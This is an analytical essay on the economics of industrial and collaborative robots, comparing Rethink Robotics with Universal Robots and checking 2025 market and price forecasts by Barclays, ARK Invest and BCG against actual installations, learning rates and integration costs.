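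Rethink was running out of cash by 2018, and its board looked for a buyer. A Chinese company backed out because it feared an objection from the US committee that reviews foreign investments. *Cobot Maker Rethink Robotics Shuts Down* (Demaitre, 2018) reports that Rethink closed on October 3, 2018, when it had 91 employees. Hahn Group, a German automation company, bought Rethink's patents and designs.

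### Universal Robots

Universal Robots was founded in 2005. Its founders were researching robotics at a university in Denmark when the Danish food ministry set out to get more robots into food factories. They found that existing robots were heavy, expensive and very hard to program, which made them unsuitable for an industry that changes its products with the seasons.

Universal Robots released its first arm in 2008. It was smaller, slower and weaker than a conventional arm, with similar precision. The company sold the arm alone and kept the design open so that other companies could supply grippers, cameras and sensors for it. Rethink's robots came with their own grippers and vision system and were hard to customise. Esben Østergaard, one of Universal Robots' Danish founders, described its strategy as making one universal product and shipping a lot of it. This was closer to how the personal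 computer spread than Rethink's approach was.

In 2015 Universal Robots sold 3,500 arms and made a pre-tax profit of $9.6 million on revenue of $61.4 million. Teradyne, an American maker of electronic test equipment, bought the company that year for about $285 million in cash, plus up to $65 million if Universal Robots met its targets. Universal Robots sold its 25,000th arm in September 2018, and its revenue for that year approached $250 million.

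### Why the cheaper robot lost

Rethink's Sawyer sold for around $26,000 with accessories, according to Maeder, while Universal Robots told ASME that its own robots started at closer to $50,000. The true price gap is uncertain, since the $50,000 may include equipment besides the arm. Based on its revenue and unit sales, Universal Robots received only about $17,600 per arm in 2015, but it sold through distributors, who add their own margin. Still, people who compared the two companies' robots generally considered Rethink's cheaper.

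A price gap of that size matters less than it seems once a robot is at work. Suppose one arm costs $24,000 more than another and both run one shift a day for five years, or about 10,000 hours. The difference comes to $2.40 an hour. If a worker costs $30 an hour, the cheaper arm loses its price advantage once it needs about five extra minutes of attention every hour. Rapid-Line's troubleshooting could easily have taken that much time, and the factory also loses output while the machine tool stands idle.

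The best direct comparison comes from Numatic Engineering, a California firm that tried to sell robots from both Rethink and Universal Robots. It became a Rethink distributor in 2013 and sold no robots in the first 12 months. After switching to Universal Robots, it sold one arm in the first week and 18 in the first year, and was on course to pass 300 in total by the end of 2018. Because the seller was the same, a better sales force can't explain the difference. Timing may explain some of it, since demand for cobots was growing.

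Universal Robots also benefited from a four-year head start. Teradyne later bought the company, negotiated lower prices from suppliers and simplified assembly, but Universal Robots was already well ahead by then. Many of the people who blame Rethink's hardware are former distributors with their own disappointments to explain, but Maeder, who had backed Rethink, says much the same about the springs.

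Rethink's mistake was to cut the price of its robot by reducing the precision that customers were paying for. A cheap, slow computer can still calculate a payroll correctly if its owner runs it overnight, but an arm that misses the machine tool by a centimetre has failed at the job.

### What became of the two companies

Hahn kept Sawyer on sale for a time, and the Rethink name returned on new products in September 2024. ASME's *Rethink Robotics Returns* describes seven Reacher arms with payloads of up to about 30 kilograms, a mobile platform called Ryder, and Riser, which combines the two. A vice president of the revived business said that Baxter and Sawyer had not suited heavy or highly precise factory work. She promoted the new arms for their precision, speed and reliability, the qualities that had made Rethink's old rival successful.

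Universal Robots, the best-selling cobot company of the 2010s, stayed in business but stopped growing quickly. By Teradyne's figures, its revenue was about $311 million in 2021 and $326 million in 2022, then fell to $304 million in 2023 and $293 million in 2024. The 2024 figure was less than a fifth higher than revenue six years earlier. In early 2025 Teradyne laid off about a tenth of the staff in its robotics division, which also includes a maker of mobile robots.

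Universal Robots' sales grew more slowly than its early growth suggested. In 2016 Østergaard said that unit sales had roughly doubled every year for six years. Robohub assumed a lower rate of 75 percent a year and calculated that the company would reach its new factory's capacity of 33,000 arms a year by the end of 2019. At that rate it would have sold nearly 40,000 arms in total by September 2018, but it had sold 25,000.

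### The forecasts for 2025

In June 2016, analysts at Barclays estimated that the cobot market would grow from $116 million in 2015 to $11.5 billion in 2025. That was about the size of the entire industrial robot market at the time. A Barclays slide in the German trade magazine Computer&AUTOMATION shows sales of around 700,000 units.

Several other forecasters predicted similar amounts. *Taking control*, a report on robots and risk, lists forecasts by the investment firm Loup Ventures and the research company MarketsandMarkets. Control Design's *Tractica says cobot market to reach $9.7 billion by 2025* reports another, and Grand View Research assumed growth of 44.5 percent a year in *Collaborative Robots Market Worth $10.1 Billion by 2025* (2019). The exception was ABI Research's *SMBs to Drive Collaborative Robotics Growth* (2018), whose figure was just over a tenth of Barclays'.

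The best figures for actual sales come from Interact Analysis, an automation market research firm, which published two summaries of the same study in June 2026. *Collaborative robots shipments will more than double by 2030* puts 2025 shipments at nearly 58,000, and *Strong 17.3% Growth Forecast for Collaborative Robot Shipments from 2025-30* gives about 57,000, with revenue of slightly more than $1.2 billion.

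| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Revenue in 2025 | Units in 2025 | Revenue per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | 2016 | $11.5 billion | about 700,000 | about $16,000 |
| Loup Ventures | 2017 | about $9 billion | 434,404 | about $21,000 |
| MarketsandMarkets | 2018 | $12 billion | not given | |
| Tractica | not given | $9.7 billion | not given | |
| Grand View Research | 2019 | $10.1 billion | not given | |
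| ABI Research | 2018 | $1.23 billion | "hundreds of thousands" | at most about $6,000 |
| **Actual (Interact Analysis)** | | **$1.2 billion** | **nearly 58,000** | **about $21,000** |

Most of the forecasts were eight to ten times too high. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that just over 600,000 industrial robots of all kinds went into service in 2025, fewer than Barclays' figure of 700,000 for cobots alone.

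Cobots still became a fast-growing niche. Measured from Barclays' starting point, the market grew about tenfold in ten years, or 26 percent a year. Barclays had forecast nearly hundredfold growth, or 58 percent a year.

The forecasters' main mistake was overestimating how many customers would want cobots at prices they had predicted roughly correctly. Loup Ventures' figures imply revenue of about $21,000 per cobot, almost exactly the actual figure, but its unit forecast was more than seven times too high. Barclays expected cobots to be somewhat cheaper than they turned out to be, but the price difference alone could explain its error only if demand had a price elasticity of about 10.

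Much of the error came from overestimating demand from small factories. Barclays' forecast relied on many small and medium-sized companies automating for the first time, and ABI expected them to drive "explosive" growth. Sales of 700,000 cobots a year would have equalled about one for every nine of the world's 6 million smaller manufacturers. Interact Analysis says slow adoption by these firms is constraining sales in Europe and the Americas. The largest buyers of cobots are industries that already had plenty of robots. The car industry buys the most worldwide, according to *Global Collaborative Robot Shipment Growth Drops to New 13.8% Low in 2024*, and the electronics industry buys the most in China.

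Cobots also proved less distinct from other robots than their name suggests. EU-OSHA, citing the IFR, notes that a large share of them work near people but not really with them. ABI Research's *The Collaborative Robot Market Will Exceed US$11 Billion by 2030* (2019) similarly attributes most of a cobot's value to being easy to use, reprogram and move, and to a lower total cost than an industrial system. These are good reasons to choose a cobot over another robot, but they create few new uses for robots.

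### ABI's two forecasts

ABI's 2018 revenue forecast was within a few percent of the actual figure, but it conflicts with other numbers in the same announcement, so its accuracy may have been partly luck. ABI expected revenue to rise from $292 million in 2017 to $1.23 billion in 2025, or about 20 percent a year. The announcement also gives a growth rate of 49.8 percent, which would have taken revenue past $7 billion. The unit forecast doesn't fit the revenue forecast either, because even 200,000 cobots would have had to sell for about $6,000 each to bring in $1.23 billion.

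By August 2019 ABI had become much more optimistic. It estimated 2019 revenue at $711 million, compared with the roughly $420 million implied by its earlier forecast, and predicted $11.8 billion for 2030. Growth at a constant annual rate between those figures would have produced about $3.3 billion in 2025, nearly three times the actual revenue. ABI had replaced the most accurate forecast in the table after 18 months with a less accurate one, apparently because the market had recently grown quickly.

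Grand View later valued the collaborative robot market at $1.23 billion in 2022 and forecast growth of 32 percent a year up to 2030, which would take it to about $11 billion. It had previously forecast that the market would be close to that size in 2025.

Interact Analysis expects far less, with revenue of $2.3 to $2.4 billion in 2030, but its forecasts have slipped too. Food Logistics' *Cobots Market Poised for New Growth Cycle* reports that the firm's 2025 study forecast shipments of about 125,000 in 2029. The 2026 study forecasts 129,000 in 2030. This one-year slip is small compared with the errors of the 2010s, and revising forecasts annually makes large errors less likely.

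### The IFR's count

In 2018 the IFR called forecasts for cobots "often over-hyped" and estimated that only 4 percent of the 381,000 industrial robots installed in 2017, or about 15,000, were collaborative. According to IFR's *How robots work alongside humans*, the share rose to 10.5 percent of 541,302 robots in 2023, or about 57,000 cobots. Interact Analysis counted about the same number in 2025, and its growth rates imply only about 44,000 for 2023. For 2024, Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026*, a compilation of public figures, puts the IFR's share at close to 12 percent, or about 65,000 cobots, compared with about 50,000 on Interact Analysis's count.

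Definitions probably account for much of the gap. The IFR counts robots that their makers designed for collaborative use, including those that follow a national or in-house safety standard instead of the main international one. It leaves out ordinary robots that become safe only through external scanners or sensors. It also leaves out cobots in places such as hospitals and kitchens, while Interact Analysis covers manufacturing, logistics and "other applications". The IFR's figure is higher despite this narrower coverage, probably because it accepts some designs as collaborative that Interact Analysis does not. The boundary is getting harder to draw as makers sell heavier "industrial cobots", such as a 40-kilogram model from the Chinese company JAKA.

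The forecasts were too high whichever count is used. On the IFR's figures, cobots were about a tenth of robot installations, compared with a forecast of 34 percent of robot sales by 2025 that appears in both Crowe's article and *Taking control*. Their share of revenue is even smaller. The IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) valued all industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion, roughly 14 times Interact Analysis's figure for cobots.

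### The Chinese price war

From 2021 to 2024, Chinese cobot makers fought an intense price war. China's share of world shipments rose from 28.9 percent in 2018 to 54.7 percent in 2025, but its share of revenue in 2025 was only 35 percent. Dividing revenue by units gives an average of about $13,500 per cobot in China and $30,000 elsewhere. RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025* (2026) reports that North American companies ordered 2,953 cobots worth $85 million in the last quarter of 2025, or about $29,000 each, which is close to the average outside China. The other robots they ordered cost an average of about $67,000.

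Cobots cost less than half as much in China as in the rest of the world, but they do not seem to be more popular there relative to other robots, which suggests that price is not the main obstacle. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the IFR, and bought about 31,000 cobots, according to Interact Analysis, a ratio of 9 percent. The same calculation for the rest of the world gives 10 or 11 percent. China buys far more cobots than any other country, but it also buys far more robots of every kind. The comparison is imperfect because other robots may be cheaper in China too, and lower wages make any robot less attractive.

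The yearly figures also show no surge in sales of the kind a computing-style forecast would predict. In 2024, average revenue per cobot in China fell by 7.9 percent, and world shipments grew by 13.8 percent, the slowest growth recorded up to then. In 2025, average revenue per cobot in China fell by only 0.35 percent, and world shipments grew by 14.5 percent. Interact Analysis lists lower costs among the reasons for growth in 2025, but it gives most weight to new equipment for electronics factories, a recovery in semiconductors and more automation in warehouses. A price cut may take more than a year to affect orders, so two years of data can't establish how sensitive buyers are to price.

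Lower prices held back revenue, which grew by less than 10 percent in 2024 and by 10.5 percent in 2025, more slowly than shipments in both years. The worldwide average price of a cobot fell by about 3.5 percent in 2025, even though the Chinese average was nearly flat. Part of this fall came from China's growing share of shipments, since cobots sold there cost less than half as much as those sold elsewhere.

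The price war also makes it risky to infer an experience curve from cobot prices. A company can cut prices because its costs have fallen or because it is giving up profit to win customers, and only the first kind of cut can continue for long. Prices fell 7.9 percent in 2024 but did not fall at the same rate the next year. Interact Analysis says Chinese suppliers are now putting value ahead of volume, while higher costs for labour, energy and regulation are keeping prices up in Europe and the United States.

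Over a longer period, average revenue per cobot has fallen only modestly after inflation. Universal Robots received about $17,600 per arm in 2015, and the world average in 2025 was about $21,000. Newer cobots often carry heavier loads, so buyers are getting more for their money. By late 2018, Universal Robots had made 25,000 arms and had over half the market, which suggests a world total of under 50,000. Shipments from 2023 to 2025 added about 150,000. Cumulative production therefore doubled at least twice in the seven years after 2018, and a learning rate of 20 percent would have cut the price of a given cobot by at least 36 percent. Some of that saving may have gone into stronger arms, but small factories did not get the steadily cheaper robots they were supposedly waiting for.

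## Industrial robot prices and the forecasts made for 2025

Cobots are only about a tenth of the robots that factories install, so the failed forecasts for them don't show how the much larger market for industrial robots would respond to falling prices. Two organisations made detailed forecasts of that market for 2025, and they openly disagreed about cost. In 2015 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) expected prices to fall by more than a fifth by 2025, when factories would have 4 million robots. In 2017 ARK Invest, an American investment firm, expected prices to fall by 50 to 60 percent and sales to reach 3.4 million robots a year.

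By the IFR's count, factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025 and had 5 million in use. BCG's forecast of the number in use was a fifth too low, and ARK's forecast of sales was more than five times too high.

### What robots have cost

No single series tracks robot prices from the early days to the present. For 1990 to 2005, economists often rely on two indices that the IFR compiled for the United States, Italy, France, Germany, the UK and Sweden. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022) explains that only one of them is adjusted for changes in quality.

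*Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), a study of robots and productivity in 17 countries, found that the price of a robot roughly halved between 1990 and 2005, while the quality-adjusted price fell by about 80 percent. *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, Robohub's summary of the study, attributes the quality-adjusted fall to rapid technological change.

Between 1990 and 2005, the price of robots halved, a fall of about 4.5 percent a year. The quality-adjusted price fell to a fifth, or about 10 percent a year. That is about as fast as the price of solar modules fell, but the price of computation was falling by about 47 percent a year. The two robot indices differ because robots improved, and a typical robot of 2005 counted as two and a half robots of 1990 in the adjusted index.

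That figure deserves some caution. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) notes that the price data came from a survey of only some robot producers, and producers may overstate how much their products have improved. The six countries also do not include Japan, which had more robots than any of them.

*Measuring Robot Quality* (Fujiwara, Kimoto and colleagues, 2021) provides a separate estimate for Japan. It divides a plain price index, built from the Japan Robot Association's shipment figures for 1990 to 2018, by the Bank of Japan's index of robot prices, which holds quality constant. If the plain index stays level for a year while the Bank's index falls by 4 percent, buyers are paying the same amount for a robot that is about 4 percent better.

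By this measure, quality improved about 3 percentage points a year more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s. The slowdown appeared with all three methods the researchers used to build the plain index. Over a decade, robots that improve by 6 percent a year become 79 percent better, while those that improve by 3 percent a year become only 34 percent better. Fujiwara and colleagues warn that their method misses software that lets a robot do new kinds of work, so it may understate recent progress.

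The available figures since 2018 are average selling prices, which Interact Analysis calculates by dividing robot suppliers' revenue by the number of robots they ship. Robotics 24/7's *Global industrial robot shipments declined in 2024, recovery expected in 2025* (2025) reports that this average fell from about $31,100 in 2018 to $25,600 in 2024, with a temporary rise during the supply shortages of 2022.

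The IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019) values the 422,271 robots installed in 2018 at $16.5 billion, excluding software and peripherals, or about $39,100 each. Dividing the IFR's $16.7 billion figure for 2024 by the 542,076 installations in Müller (2025), *World Robotics 2025*, gives an average of about $30,800 per robot.

| Price series | Period | Corrected for quality? | Total fall | Fall per year |
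|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFR index, six countries | 1990–2005 | No | about 50% | 4.5% |
| IFR index, six countries | 1990–2005 | Yes | about 80% | 10% |
| Interact Analysis average | 2018–2024 | No | 18% | 3.2% |
| IFR value divided by installations | 2018–2024 | No | 21% | 3.9% |

The two recent averages differ by a fifth or more, probably because the IFR projects its total from values that national associations report, while Interact Analysis uses its own estimates of suppliers' revenue. Their rates of decline are fairly similar.

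### Inflation, the yen and product mix

The recent averages are not adjusted for inflation, and US consumer prices rose by about 25 percent between 2018 and 2024. After adjustment, the price of a robot fell by about 34 percent on Interact Analysis's figures and 37 percent on the IFR's. The adjusted fall is more relevant to a buyer choosing between a robot and a worker, since wages rose too.

Exchange rates had the opposite effect. Japanese companies took 47 percent of the world's robot revenue in 2024, and the yen had lost more than a quarter of its value against the dollar since 2018. If those companies had kept their yen prices unchanged, the average dollar price would have fallen by about 15 percent with no improvement in manufacturing. They also sell in other currencies and change their prices, so the real effect was probably smaller, but it could still account for a good part of the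 decline.

The mix of robots has also shifted. Jurkat and colleagues report that many recent robots are small and therefore cheap, which lowers the average price. Robots also cost less in the Asia-Pacific region than elsewhere, according to The Robot Report's *Global industrial robot market contracted 5.8% last year, reports Interact Analysis* (2025). Regional figures in IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) show that the share of installations in Asia and Australia rose from about 68 percent in 2018 to about 75 percent in 2024. If a robot had cost $25,000 there and $45,000 everywhere else in both years, this shift alone would have lowered the world average by about 4 percent.

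Robot prices can differ greatly between regions. DBusiness' *Robot Orders Surged 6.6% in 2025 on Strong Investment in Automation* reports that North American companies ordered 10,325 robots for $579 million in the last quarter of 2025. That is about $56,000 each, more than twice Interact Analysis's world average for 2024. Price trends also differ by the job the robot does. Adachi and colleagues found that welding robots in Japan became much cheaper between 1978 and 2017, while the price of assembly robots fell less. Carmakers therefore got a bigger price cut than electronics factories, and a single average doesn't describe either very well.

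### ARK's forecast

In *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand* (August 2017), ARK analyst Sam Korus applied Wright's law to industrial robots with a learning rate of roughly 50 percent and concluded that a robot would cost less than $11,000 by 2025. He forecast that yearly sales would rise from about 380,000 in 2017 to 3.4 million. Korus updated the firm's forecast in January 2019.

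Korus criticised BCG for expecting a price of roughly $24,000. He believed BCG had assumed that material costs would stop the decline in prices and had ignored new manufacturing methods. He thought 3D printing could cut the use and weight of materials by up to 75 percent without hurting performance.

Korus checked the link between cost and price, which many forecasters skip. Robot prices had dropped by about half in a decade while the gross margins of listed robot companies stayed fairly stable, so the companies had not simply given up profit. He expected margins to change little over the next few years, but Robotics 24/7 reports that competition squeezed them badly and many newer brands gave up profit for market share. Some of the price decline since 2018 therefore happened without a matching fall in costs.

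The 50 percent learning rate rested on thin evidence. By a rough count, 1.75 million robots had been built by the end of 2006, and factories added some 2 million over the next eleven years. Cumulative production therefore little more than doubled during the decade in which Korus saw prices halve. The rate was based on that single doubling, which coincided with a shift to smaller robots and Asian buyers.

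ARK also started from a lower price than other sources reported. A fall of 50 to 60 percent to $11,000 implies an initial price of about $22,000 to $27,500, whereas Interact Analysis's average for 2018 was $31,100 and the IFR's was higher still. ARK may have used a different selection of robots, in which case its forecast and the later averages differ partly because they measured different things.

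The price and sales forecasts are also hard to reconcile. If annual sales had grown steadily from 380,000 to 3.4 million, factories would have bought about 12.6 million robots between 2018 and 2025. Cumulative production would have doubled more than twice, and at a 50 percent learning rate, two doublings cut the price by 75 percent. ARK forecast a smaller fall, so it either assumed that most of the sales growth would come very late or did not use its sales forecast in its cost curve.

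### The learning rate that robots achieved

Checking ARK's learning rate requires an estimate of the total number of robots ever produced, which can start from the IFR's figure for operational stock. Jurkat and colleagues explain that, for every country except Japan, the IFR calculates this stock by adding up the past twelve years of installations, assuming that each robot leaves service after twelve years. The stock of 2.44 million at the end of 2018 is therefore close to the total installed from 2007 to 2018. Adding the rough estimate of 1.75 million earlier robots gives about 4.2 million.

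Factories installed about 2.9 million more robots from 2019 to 2024, which took the total to about 7.1 million. That is an increase of 69 percent, or 0.76 of a doubling. Interact Analysis's average price in 2024 was 82 percent of its 2018 level. If L is the learning rate,

(1 − L)^0.76 = 0.82

and L comes out at about 23 percent. A learning rate of 50 percent would have brought the average price down to about $18,400 instead of $25,600.

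The weakest number here is the allowance for robots from before 2007. Leaving them out entirely raises the increase to 1.13 doublings, which lowers the learning rate. The choice of price series and the treatment of inflation also matter:

| Price series, 2018–2024 | Learning rate, counting all robots | Learning rate, leaving out robots from before 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis, in ordinary dollars | 23% | 16% |
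| IFR, in ordinary dollars | 27% | 19% |
| Interact Analysis, after inflation | 42% | 31% |
| IFR, after inflation | 45% | 33% |

Before adjusting for inflation, robots appear to have a learning rate of about 20 percent, which is typical for a product. After adjusting for inflation and using the fuller count of robots, the rate is close to ARK's figure. But the weak yen, the move to smaller robots and the squeeze on margins all exaggerate the fall in cost, while unrecorded improvements in quality hide some of it. The data cover only six years and less than one doubling, which is too little to separate these effects. ARK's learning rate was probably too high, but its sales forecast was much further off.

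Korus doesn't say whether the $11,000 allows for inflation. If it is in 2017 dollars, it equals about $14,000 in 2024 dollars, still little more than half of Interact Analysis's average.

### The demand that ARK assumed

ARK's forecast also contains an elasticity, although Korus doesn't state one. Sales of 3.4 million would have been 8.9 times the 2017 level. For changes this large, the calculation has to compound the effect of each one-percent price cut, so the elasticity is

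ε = ln(sales after ÷ sales before) ÷ ln(price before ÷ price after)

The elasticity is about 3.2 if the price falls by 50 percent (a price ratio of 2) and about 2.4 if it falls by 60 percent (a ratio of 2.5). Both figures attribute all of the growth to price, as Korus largely did. He based the sales forecast on the price elasticity of the 2010s and treated better robot capabilities as a possible extra.

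At a 50 percent learning rate, steady growth requires an elasticity of 1. An elasticity above 2.4 is far higher, so each price cut would bring in enough new buyers to make growth speed up.

Korus's own history of the market gave a reason for doubt. He writes that lower prices caused the robot market to shrink before 2000. A price cut reduces revenue only if elasticity is below 1, so his account implies that buyers were insensitive to price for decades and then became very sensitive to it. Something other than their price sensitivity might have changed in the 2010s.

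The IFR's regional figures suggest that a rapid expansion of factories in Asia may have contributed to the growth in robot installations. Between 2014 and 2017, yearly installations rose by about 180,000, and Asia and Australia accounted for four-fifths of the increase. Their installations more than doubled, while Europe's rose by 46 percent and the Americas' by 39 percent. Faster price declines in Asia could also explain this pattern, but ARK's method would count the whole increase as a response to cheaper robots in either case.

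Adachi and colleagues offer a better estimate of elasticity, using Japanese data from 1978 to 2017. Industries bought different kinds of robot, whose prices fell at different rates. By comparing industries, the researchers could separate the effect of price from a boom that lifted every industry at once. A one percent fall in price led to 1.54 percent more robots. The main result held when they left out the car and electronics industries, whose heavy buying might have affected prices.

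Even 1.54 may be too high for price alone. Adachi and colleagues use falling prices as a stand-in for all technical progress in robots, including the ability to do new tasks. Their model also concerns the robots that an industry uses, whereas ARK forecast yearly sales, so applying their figure to sales is only approximate. With that reservation, it is possible to see how much each of ARK's two assumptions contributed to the error, starting from sales of 380,000:

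| | Price falls 50–60% (ARK) | Price falls 34% (2018–2024, after inflation) | Price falls 18% (2018–2024, ordinary dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 2.4 to 3.2 (ARK) | 3.4 million | 1.0 to 1.4 million | 0.6 to 0.7 million |
| Elasticity of 1.54 (Adachi and colleagues) | 1.1 to 1.6 million | 0.7 million | 0.5 million |

The actual figure was just over 0.6 million. Even if ARK had forecast the price correctly, an elasticity of 1.54 would have cut its sales forecast by more than half. The explanation for the rest of the error depends on whether prices are adjusted for inflation. Without the adjustment, the price forecast explains nearly all of the error. With it, prices fell further, and ARK's elasticity would have overpredicted sales even with the correct price.

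Annual sales did not follow prices closely either. Robot prices rose temporarily in 2022, yet installations reached a record that year. In 2024, the average price tracked by Interact Analysis fell by 3.6 percent, more than in previous years, but shipments also fell by 2.4 percent. High interest rates and weak manufacturing investment influenced orders more than robot prices did.

One reason for this is that the arm accounts for only about a third of the total cost. IFR's *Robot investment reaches record 16.5 billion USD* estimates that the robots of 2018 cost about $50 billion including software, peripherals and engineering, three times the value of the robots alone. If those other costs stay the same, halving the price of the arm lowers the total by only a sixth. For sales to rise ninefold in response, the elasticity of demand with respect to total cost would have to be about 12. Korus expected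 installation and integration to get cheaper because robots would need little programming and no cages, but he gave no figures.

### BCG's forecast

The Boston Consulting Group costed five common types of robot installation across 21 industries in 25 exporting countries, more than 2,600 combinations in all. For each combination, it compared the cost of using a robot with the cost of labour and estimated how quickly manufacturers would switch. Consultancy.uk's *Robots will perform 25% of industrial work by 2025* (2015) reports that robots would start to beat human labour on cost in electrical equipment in 2018, while workers in furniture factories would remain competitive until 2023.

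BCG expected the price of hardware and its software to fall by more than 20 percent over the decade, and performance to improve by around 5 percent a year. Together, these changes would roughly halve the quality-adjusted price. BCG was therefore quite optimistic about technical progress, but it did not expect that progress to increase sales ninefold.

| | ARK (2017, updated 2019) | BCG (2015) | What happened |
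|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a robot | under $11,000 in 2025 | about $24,000 in 2025, according to ARK | $25,600 (Interact Analysis) or $30,800 (IFR) in 2024 |
| Robots installed in 2025 | 3.4 million | over 500,000, or over 700,000 in an aggressive scenario | just over 600,000 |
| Robots in use in 2025 | not given | 4 million | 5 million |
| Share of tasks that robots do | not given | about 25% | not measured |

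Installations were between BCG's two scenarios. Interact Analysis' *Annual industrial robot shipments 'will reach more than 760k units in 2030'* (2026) gives a lower count for 2025, 549,555 robots, which is closer to BCG's main scenario. The stock of robots grew about 12 percent a year from BCG's starting figure of 1.4 million, compared with BCG's forecast of 10 percent.

The stock of robots is easier to forecast than a single year's installations. The IFR calculates the 2025 stock by adding up twelve years of installations, so good and bad years partly cancel out. If factories had installed 20 percent fewer robots in 2025, the stock would have been only about 2 percent lower. Annual installations are therefore a fairer basis for comparing BCG and ARK, and BCG's forecast was still far better on that measure.

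BCG's forecast was less accurate on timing. Yearly installations passed 500,000 in 2021, four years ahead of its main scenario, and then hardly grew until 2025. BCG was also badly wrong about who would buy the robots. It expected China's share to rise from slightly below 20 percent to slightly above it, and the US share to reach almost 20 percent. At the end of 2024, China had 43.5 percent of the world's robots and the United States had 8.4 percent. China accounted for 59 percent of installations in 2025.

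BCG's forecast looks considerably less successful when China is separated from the rest of the world. If China had a fifth of the 4 million robots, the rest of the world would have had about 3.2 million, but it had 2.6 million at the end of 2024. BCG was too optimistic about countries outside China, and Chinese demand more than made up the difference. Comparing robot costs with wages would favour adoption in high-wage countries such as the United States, but these countries adopted robots more slowly than BCG's analysis implied.

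### The share of tasks

BCG also forecast that robots would perform about 25 percent of the tasks that could be automated, up from about 10 percent in 2015. It expected the share to exceed 40 percent in some industries. These forecasts concern the work robots do, which is the last step from cost to use, and nobody appears to have published a measurement that would test them.

The closest published statistic is robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Müller gives a world average of 177 for 2024. IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) gives 152, but it uses a new baseline, so the lower figure does not show a decline. Like the operational stock, density counts robots regardless of how many hours they work.

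As a rough check, suppose robots did a quarter of all manufacturing work, measured by the labour it would otherwise take, and people did the rest. For every 10,000 workers, robots would then do the work of another 3,333. At 177 robots per 10,000 workers, each robot would have to replace about 19 people, which is implausible even for a fast machine running three shifts. BCG counted only tasks that could be automated, so the requirement is lower, by an amount that depends on which tasks qualify.

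The evidence that robots do useful work is better than the evidence about how much of the work they do. Graetz and Michaels estimate that the growing use of robots added about 0.37 percentage points to yearly labour productivity growth across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They found no significant fall in total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it declined.

### Why the slower cost curve did better

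BCG's price forecast was closer to what happened, and because it predicted a smaller price change, its sales forecast was less sensitive to errors about how demand responds to price. If the price falls by 20 percent, sales rise by 25 percent with an elasticity of 1 and by 95 percent with an elasticity of 3. If the price falls by 50 percent, sales double in the first case and rise eightfold in the second. A steep cost curve therefore magnifies an error in elasticity, and ARK had estimated its elasticity from a boom.

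BCG's method also limited demand, because BCG counted particular tasks in particular industries and estimated when a robot would be worth buying for each. Once a car plant has robots on all its welding lines, a further price cut does not create more car bodies to weld. A constant elasticity has no such limit, so ARK could apply the same percentage response all the way to 3.4 million robots a year without identifying the jobs they would do.

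A forecast that assumed no steep cost curve also came close. In 2019 the IFR's statistics director, Christopher Müller, predicted in *Strong performance in the US, Europe and Japan drives global industrial robot sales* that about 421,000 robots would be installed that year and that installations would grow by an average of 12 percent a year from 2020 to 2022, which implies about 590,000 in 2022. Factories installed about 550,000 in 2022, despite a pandemic that the forecast had not included. Steady growth towards ARK's target would have required about 1.5 million that year.

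ARK's forecast of 3.4 million industrial robot installations in 2025 required growth of about 31 percent a year from 2017, but installations grew by only 6 percent in 2018. ARK could have noticed the gap when it updated its forecast in January 2019, although the full-year figures were not yet out. It left the forecast unchanged.

The IFR now expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If growth continued at that rate, annual installations would reach the level ARK forecast for 2025 in about 2050.

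## Why cheaper robot arms did not make automation cheap

Some large European manufacturers scrap their robots when a production line closes, because adapting them to another job costs more than it saves. Two companies, one of them a carmaker, said this in interviews for *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020), which covered nine robot makers, research institutes and manufacturers in Germany, France and Italy. A large robot maker in the study said that robots were now inexpensive but integrating them was expensive, at four or five times the cost of the robot.

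### What a working installation includes

A robot arm comes without a gripper, so the factory has to add one that suits its parts. It usually also needs fixtures that hold each part in a known position. One manufacturer told Sanneman and colleagues that handling a new object often means redesigning the robot's whole station on the line, called a workcell, around a different gripper. Cameras can replace some of the fixtures, but the same company had a vision system that failed after small changes to the parts. Changes in the factory's lighting can also make a vision system fail.

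Safety costs depend on the job as well as the arm. In Europe the system integrator has to certify the complete installation, which surprised many buyers of arms that makers had advertised as safe. One electronics manufacturer used almost only collaborative arms but kept them all behind Plexiglass because the parts they handled had sharp edges.

The next steps are programming the robot's movements and then commissioning, which means getting the program to run reliably on the real equipment. *BANSAI* (2024), a paper on why factories have been slow to use AI in robot programming, describes the initial programming as only a small part of the effort. The robot also has to exchange signals with the machines around it, and one robot maker counted 17 to 20 communication protocols in use. The robot maker ABB estimated that setup accounts for a third of an industrial robot's lifetime cost, according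 to ARK Invest's *Could Deep Learning Grow the Robotics Market Ten-Fold (or More)?* (2016).

Estimates of installed cost usually leave out maintenance and downtime because these come after installation. The arm itself is durable. Robot makers aim for at least 16,000 hours of operation, and some models last 80,000. Stoppages often come from the parts and equipment around the arm. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* explains that in spot welding, for example, a panel slightly out of position can weaken the weld and therefore the car body.

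Estimates of the arm's share of the installed cost vary. The IFR's figures for 2018 put it at about a third, and The Robot Report also triples robot sales to estimate the full market. This ratio looks like a rule of thumb, so it can't show whether integration has become cheaper. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) puts integration at up to four times the cost of the equipment, which would make the arm as little as a fifth of the total.

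The saving from a cheaper arm is the arm's share of the total multiplied by the fall in its price:

| Estimate | Arm's share of installed cost | Saving if the arm gets 65% cheaper | Saving if the arm is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt's machine-loading example, 1983 | 44% | 29% | 44% |
| IFR, 2018 | 33% | 22% | 33% |
| Integration at four times the arm (Acemoglu and colleagues) | 20% | 13% | 20% |
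| Integration at five times the arm (robot maker in Sanneman and colleagues) | 17% | 11% | 17% |

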